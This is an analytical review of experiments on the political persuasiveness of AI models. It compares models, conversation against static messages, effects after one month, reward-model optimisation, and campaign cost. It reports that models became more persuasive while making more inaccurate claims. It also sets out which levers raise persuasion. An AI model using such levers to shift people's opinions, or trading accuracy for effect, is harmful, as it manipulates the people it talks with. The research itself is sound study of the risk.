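Nobody appears to have repeated the PNAS experiment with newer models, so the evidence on them is less direct. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, GPT-4 models did slightly better against human persuaders than GPT-3 models when model type was the only factor considered. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, but the interval ran from 0.25 in GPT-4's favour to 0.12 in GPT-3's, so the pooled studies don't establish which is more persuasive.

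OpenAI has tested static text from several generations of models, though it asked people how persuasive the text was and did not measure changes of opinion. It took posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of a view, and had evaluators rate the persuasiveness of human and model replies from 1 to 5. A model at the 80th percentile has an 80% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen human reply. The news site Ars Technica reports that the 2022 version of ChatGPT reached the 38th percentile and o1-mini, from September 2024, the 77th. According to OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* (2025), a safety report released with that model, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all fell between the 80th and 90th percentiles.

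On this measure, progress was fast until 2024 and then slowed. A second test, by OpenAI, gives the same impression. People saw pairs of short political posts by different models and chose the more persuasive one. They chose o1's posts over GPT-4o's only 53.3% of the time, and they chose GPT-4o's posts more often than those of the newer but smaller o3-mini.

Later static-text studies mostly compare AI with people, so they can't show whether larger or newer models are more persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested charity appeals by GPT-4.5, a 2025 model, in two experiments. Participants read six appeals and could give away part of a 10-cent bonus. The AI's appeals outperformed those by people with a background in behavioural science in one experiment and those by laypeople with a financial incentive in the other.

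The largest recent comparison of frontier models, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), tested seven models on 19,145 people in conversations with a median length of seven turns. The conversations were about in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants and a $15 minimum wage. In the second round, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on the side it argued for by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8.

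This ranking depends on the models' instructions. When the researchers simply told the models to persuade, GPT-5 came first with 20.4 points, ahead of Claude's 17.4. When they told the models to rely on information, GPT-5 fell to 11.0 and Claude rose to 20.3.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their two rounds allow a rough check, with Grok 4, which took part in both, as the baseline. The raw effects are not comparable between rounds, because in the second round the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view. The table therefore shows how many percentage points each of the other models was ahead of Grok 4.

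| Developer | First round: tuition, minimum wage | Second round: tuition, minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 3.6, 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 7.3, 6.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.2, −1.0 | GPT-5: 3.8, 3.8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 2.1, 1.4 | Gemini 3: 3.2, 2.9 |

On both issues, every newer model did better relative to Grok 4 than its predecessor had. This fits the researchers' conclusion but doesn't establish it. The effects behind these differences have standard errors of more than a point, and much larger ones for tuition in the second round. Grok 4 may also have performed worse because the set-up changed. Even a real improvement in conversation might come from handling people's replies better, which would not make a leaflet more persuasive.

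Automated tests, in which other AI models usually stand in for the audience, can cover newer models cheaply. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine such tests on fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. More capable models scored higher on most of the tests of honest persuasion. But the tests ranked the models quite differently, with an average correlation of 0.25 between rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. Refusals explain part of this, because models got no credit for tasks they declined, and they mostly declined the manipulative ones.

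It is also unclear how well such scores predict human readers' reactions. When Anthropic tried to automate its own experiment in 2024, the models' scores did not correlate well with people's. Anthropic suspected that models favoured their own arguments or were too ready to agree.

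## Does a conversation with an AI persuade more than reading its message?

Chen and colleagues ranked models by how far they moved opinion in conversation, but didn't compare these conversations with written messages by the same models. The largest experiment to include a group that read a static message found that conversation was clearly more persuasive, while two smaller ones found no advantage.

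### The largest test

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that argued for one side. Some instead read a static 200-word message, written by GPT-4o in one study and GPT-4.5 in another.

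GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further in conversation than with its message (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 4.43). For GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.60 points (2.55 to 4.65). The researchers give these gains as 41% and 52%, which allows a check on the effect of the messages themselves:

effect of the message = gain in points ÷ percentage gain

This puts the effect of a single message at 7.2 points for GPT-4o (2.94 ÷ 0.41) and 6.9 for GPT-4.5 (3.60 ÷ 0.52). The paper also reports 6.9 for GPT-4.5, but it reports 6.1 for GPT-4o, which would make the gain from conversation 48% instead of 41%. The 6.1 may come from a smaller sample, since it matches a table of results for participants followed over the next month. The discrepancy doesn't affect the 2.94-point gain.

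### One month later

In the GPT-4o study, the researchers asked people for their opinions again after a month. The table gives the effects in points.

| | Conversation | Message | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 8.80 | 6.05 | 2.75 |
| After one month | 3.17 | 3.00 | 0.17 |
| Share remaining | 36% | 50% | – |

The immediate gap differs slightly from 2.94 because the researchers estimated that figure by comparing the two groups directly. After one month, conversation had almost no advantage left. Its effect lasted, as Hackenburg and colleagues stress, but so did the effect of the message. The gap shrank by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.019). The one-month estimates are imprecise, though. A rough calculation from their standard errors is consistent with conversation leading by almost 2 points or the message leading by slightly less than that.

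Nobody has established why the advantage faded. People may have reported some extra agreement out of politeness to the AI, which should disappear once the conversation is over. They may also forget the details of a long conversation faster than the main point of a short text. No such follow-up exists for GPT-4.5, whose initial advantage was larger.

### Scale and post-training in conversation

Larger models were also more persuasive in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale by training compute, the number of calculations in a model's first stage of training. Across all models, ten times as much compute added 1.59 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among open models that had all received the same post-training, it added 1.83 points. Among models that their developers had post-trained in different ways, the estimate was only 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85).

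The researchers' figures don't show that scale helps more in conversation than in static messages, though they suggest it may. In the earlier PNAS study, a tenfold increase in parameters added 2.9 points to the effect of a static message. That isn't equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, because larger models often train on more text as well, so ten times the parameters can require more than ten times the compute.

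Post-training made a larger difference than increasing compute. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are the same size. They estimate that using a hundred times as much compute as current frontier models would add only 3.19 points. OpenAI keeps its training methods secret, so outsiders can't tell which change made the newer version more persuasive.

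Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a "reward model", which predicts how far a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.32 points to the open models' average effect of 7.3. It raised the effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. The gain for commercial models was only 0.63 points. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect.

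Conversations with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Comparing 15.9 with the 6 or 7 points for a message would be misleading, because the researchers did not optimise the messages in the same way. They rightly left out conversations that used the reward model when comparing conversations with GPT-4.5's message.

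### Two experiments that found no advantage

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's starting position, or for one side if the person was neutral. It did so in one of four ways:

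- a generic message
- a microtargeted message, fitted to the reader's background, such as their age, religion and party
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 gave arguments
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change their minds and was told not to introduce new arguments.

The control groups read or chatted about board games.

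The researchers expected the four treatments to be increasingly persuasive in that order, from the generic message to the interview. They reasoned that having to reply should make people think harder. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory in psychology, people change their minds more, and for longer, when they think hard about an argument.

The treatments generally moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points out of 100, and neither microtargeting nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest treatment, and it had no significant effect on immigration views.

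This seems to contradict the larger study, but how strongly depends on whether we compare points or percentages. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have noticed an advantage of 3 points. But if their generic message had an effect of 3 points, a gain of 41% to 52% would be only 1.2 to 1.6 points, which they could easily have missed. Still, their results don't suggest such a gain, since the messages did slightly better than the conversations in some comparisons.

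The two studies differ even more in how far people's views moved overall. In the UK study, people who initially disagreed with the AI's side moved by an average of 15.2 points in conversation. The American participants moved by 4 points at most, although nearly all of them started opposed or neutral. They discussed two of the most divisive issues in US politics, while most of the UK study covered hundreds of issues, many less familiar. The UK study also used newer models and allowed up to ten turns.

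In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), the goal was instead to move Americans towards the midpoint of a seven-point scale on whether the US should reduce immigration. One group of 277 read a list of ten arguments, five on each side. Another group of 287 talked with GPT-4o, which could draw on the same list.

People who read the list moved 0.243 steps towards the midpoint, and people who talked with GPT-4o moved 0.144, or about 4.1 and 2.4 points on a 0–100 scale. The difference was not significant. A rough interval for it runs from the list being 4.5 points ahead to the conversation being 1.2 points ahead, so a 3-point advantage for conversation looks unlikely in this study. Walter does not describe the list as AI-written, so this isn't strictly a comparison of an AI-written message with an AI conversation. Arguments from both sides may also be better suited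 to making people more moderate than to ordinary campaigning.

People enjoyed the AI conversation more than the list and felt that it addressed their concerns better. Neither reaction predicted how much their views changed once Walter accounted for how much they had learned, how much they had reinterpreted what they already knew, and how much they trusted the source. These are correlations between answers people gave after the experiment, so they can't show what caused the change.

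### What else differs between a text and a conversation?

A conversation lets people reply, but it usually also takes longer and contains more words. The average conversation in the UK study lasted nine minutes, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute. The measured advantage of conversation therefore includes any effect of the extra time and words, as well as any effect of being able to reply.

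| Experiment | Text | Conversation | Was the content matched? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 200 words by the same model | 2 to 10 turns | No | Conversation ahead by 2.94 and 3.60 points |
| Argyle and colleagues | One message by GPT-4 | 6 turns | The main argument was similar | No clear difference |
| Walter | List of ten arguments | Live chat with GPT-4o | Same list available to the AI | Text slightly ahead, not significant |

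To check that their treatments made similar arguments, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the core argument of each text or conversation in one sentence. They converted the summaries into numbers that represent meaning and found that the treatments overlapped strongly. But a one-sentence summary leaves out most supporting facts, so one treatment could still have contained many more facts than another.

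The arguments were also imperfectly matched in Walter's experiment. The AI used a median of four of the ten listed arguments, while readers saw all ten. Seeing more arguments could explain why the list did slightly better, although only five of the ten argued against any one reader's position.

Tailoring probably explains little of the gap, at least when it means fitting arguments to facts known in advance. In the UK study, giving models personal information about people, such as their initial opinions and reasons, added 0.43 points to an average effect of 8.5. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-4 the person's background for the microtargeted message and both kinds of conversation, so the fairest comparison in their study is between that message and the conversation with arguments. They also cite an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts that found little gain from microtargeted AI messages,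 though other researchers have found significant gains.

Answering an objection that someone has just raised is a different kind of tailoring. An AI can do this in any conversation, even if it knows nothing about the person beforehand. These experiments don't isolate the effect of answering objections.

### Could the number of facts explain the gap?

Hackenburg and colleagues emphasize information density, which they define as the number of checkable factual claims the AI makes in a conversation. They randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or provide facts and evidence. The instruction to provide facts worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. "Deep canvassing", or drawing out people's views before arguing, did worse than the instruction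 to be as persuasive as possible.

Instructions that led to more claims also tended to be more persuasive. On average, each extra claim went with another 0.30 points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). As an illustration, suppose each claim really caused a gain of 0.30 points, in a text as well as in a conversation. The number of extra claims that would match the advantage of conversation is then:

GPT-4o: 2.94 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 10 claims

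GPT-4.5: 3.60 ÷ 0.30 = 12 claims

On this assumption, a message with about ten more facts could be as persuasive as the conversation with GPT-4o.

But the average conversation in the study contained only 5.6 claims. At 0.30 points per claim, those would account for 1.7 points of the gap even if the message contained no claims. The number of claims could therefore explain the whole gap only if these two models made far more claims than average in conversation, or if each claim added more than 0.30 points.

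The calculation also has a more serious problem, which is that the researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims. An instruction to provide facts may also make a model sound more confident, organise its case better or spend less time on questions, and any of these could persuade people. The results for the reward model suggest that something besides the number of claims matters. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 points, but persuasion rose by 2.32 points.

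Within Walter's AI conversations, the relationship was reversed, and each additional argument was associated with 0.10 steps less movement towards the midpoint. The extra arguments may not have caused this. An AI trying to persuade someone may keep adding arguments when the person resists, so the least persuadable people would hear the most arguments.

An AI can be more persuasive even when more of its claims are false. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused its greater persuasiveness, however. In a separate test, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive.

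A better test would fix a set of facts in advance, then randomly assign people to receive them all in one text or during a conversation. It would also vary the number of facts within each format. The experiments by Argyle and colleagues and by Walter come closer to this design than the UK study does, and neither found conversation more persuasive.

### Experts, actions and audiences

Conversation may change how AI compares with people, even where it adds little to the persuasiveness of the AI's own written message. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI clearly outperformed experts, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that a model can produce large amounts of information almost instantly. A consultant has time to look things up when writing a leaflet, but much less when someone is waiting for a reply, so part of the AI's lead may come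 from conversation being a harder format for people.

In Walter, however, the AI was not significantly more persuasive than human persuaders, even though it used twice as many arguments from the list both were given. The human persuaders could earn a $1 bonus for changing their partner's mind.

Attitude change did not predict action in the petition experiment, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In an earlier experiment on US support for Ukraine, Walter found that a chatbot arguing for the middle position made people's opinions more moderate than a neutral chatbot did. The two groups did not differ significantly in which messages they copied to send to their representative in Congress, but very few people copied any message, so the comparison could have missed a real effect. Still, we can't safely infer how many extra signatures or votes a 3-point advantage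 in opinion would produce.

A campaign's cost per persuaded voter also depends on how many people take part. With GPT-4.5, a conversation has an effect of about 10.5 points and a message 6.9, so about 660 people would need to hold the conversation to match the total effect of 1,000 people reading the message (6.9 ÷ 10.5 = 0.66). If money is the limit, the conversation is better value only if it costs less than about 1.5 times as much per person as the message, including the cost of finding people willing to talk.

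These figures use opinions measured immediately afterwards. With the one-month results for GPT-4o, the campaign would need about 950 conversations to have the same effect as 1,000 people reading the message (3.00 ÷ 3.17 = 0.95). The message would be better value if a conversation cost over about 6% more per person.
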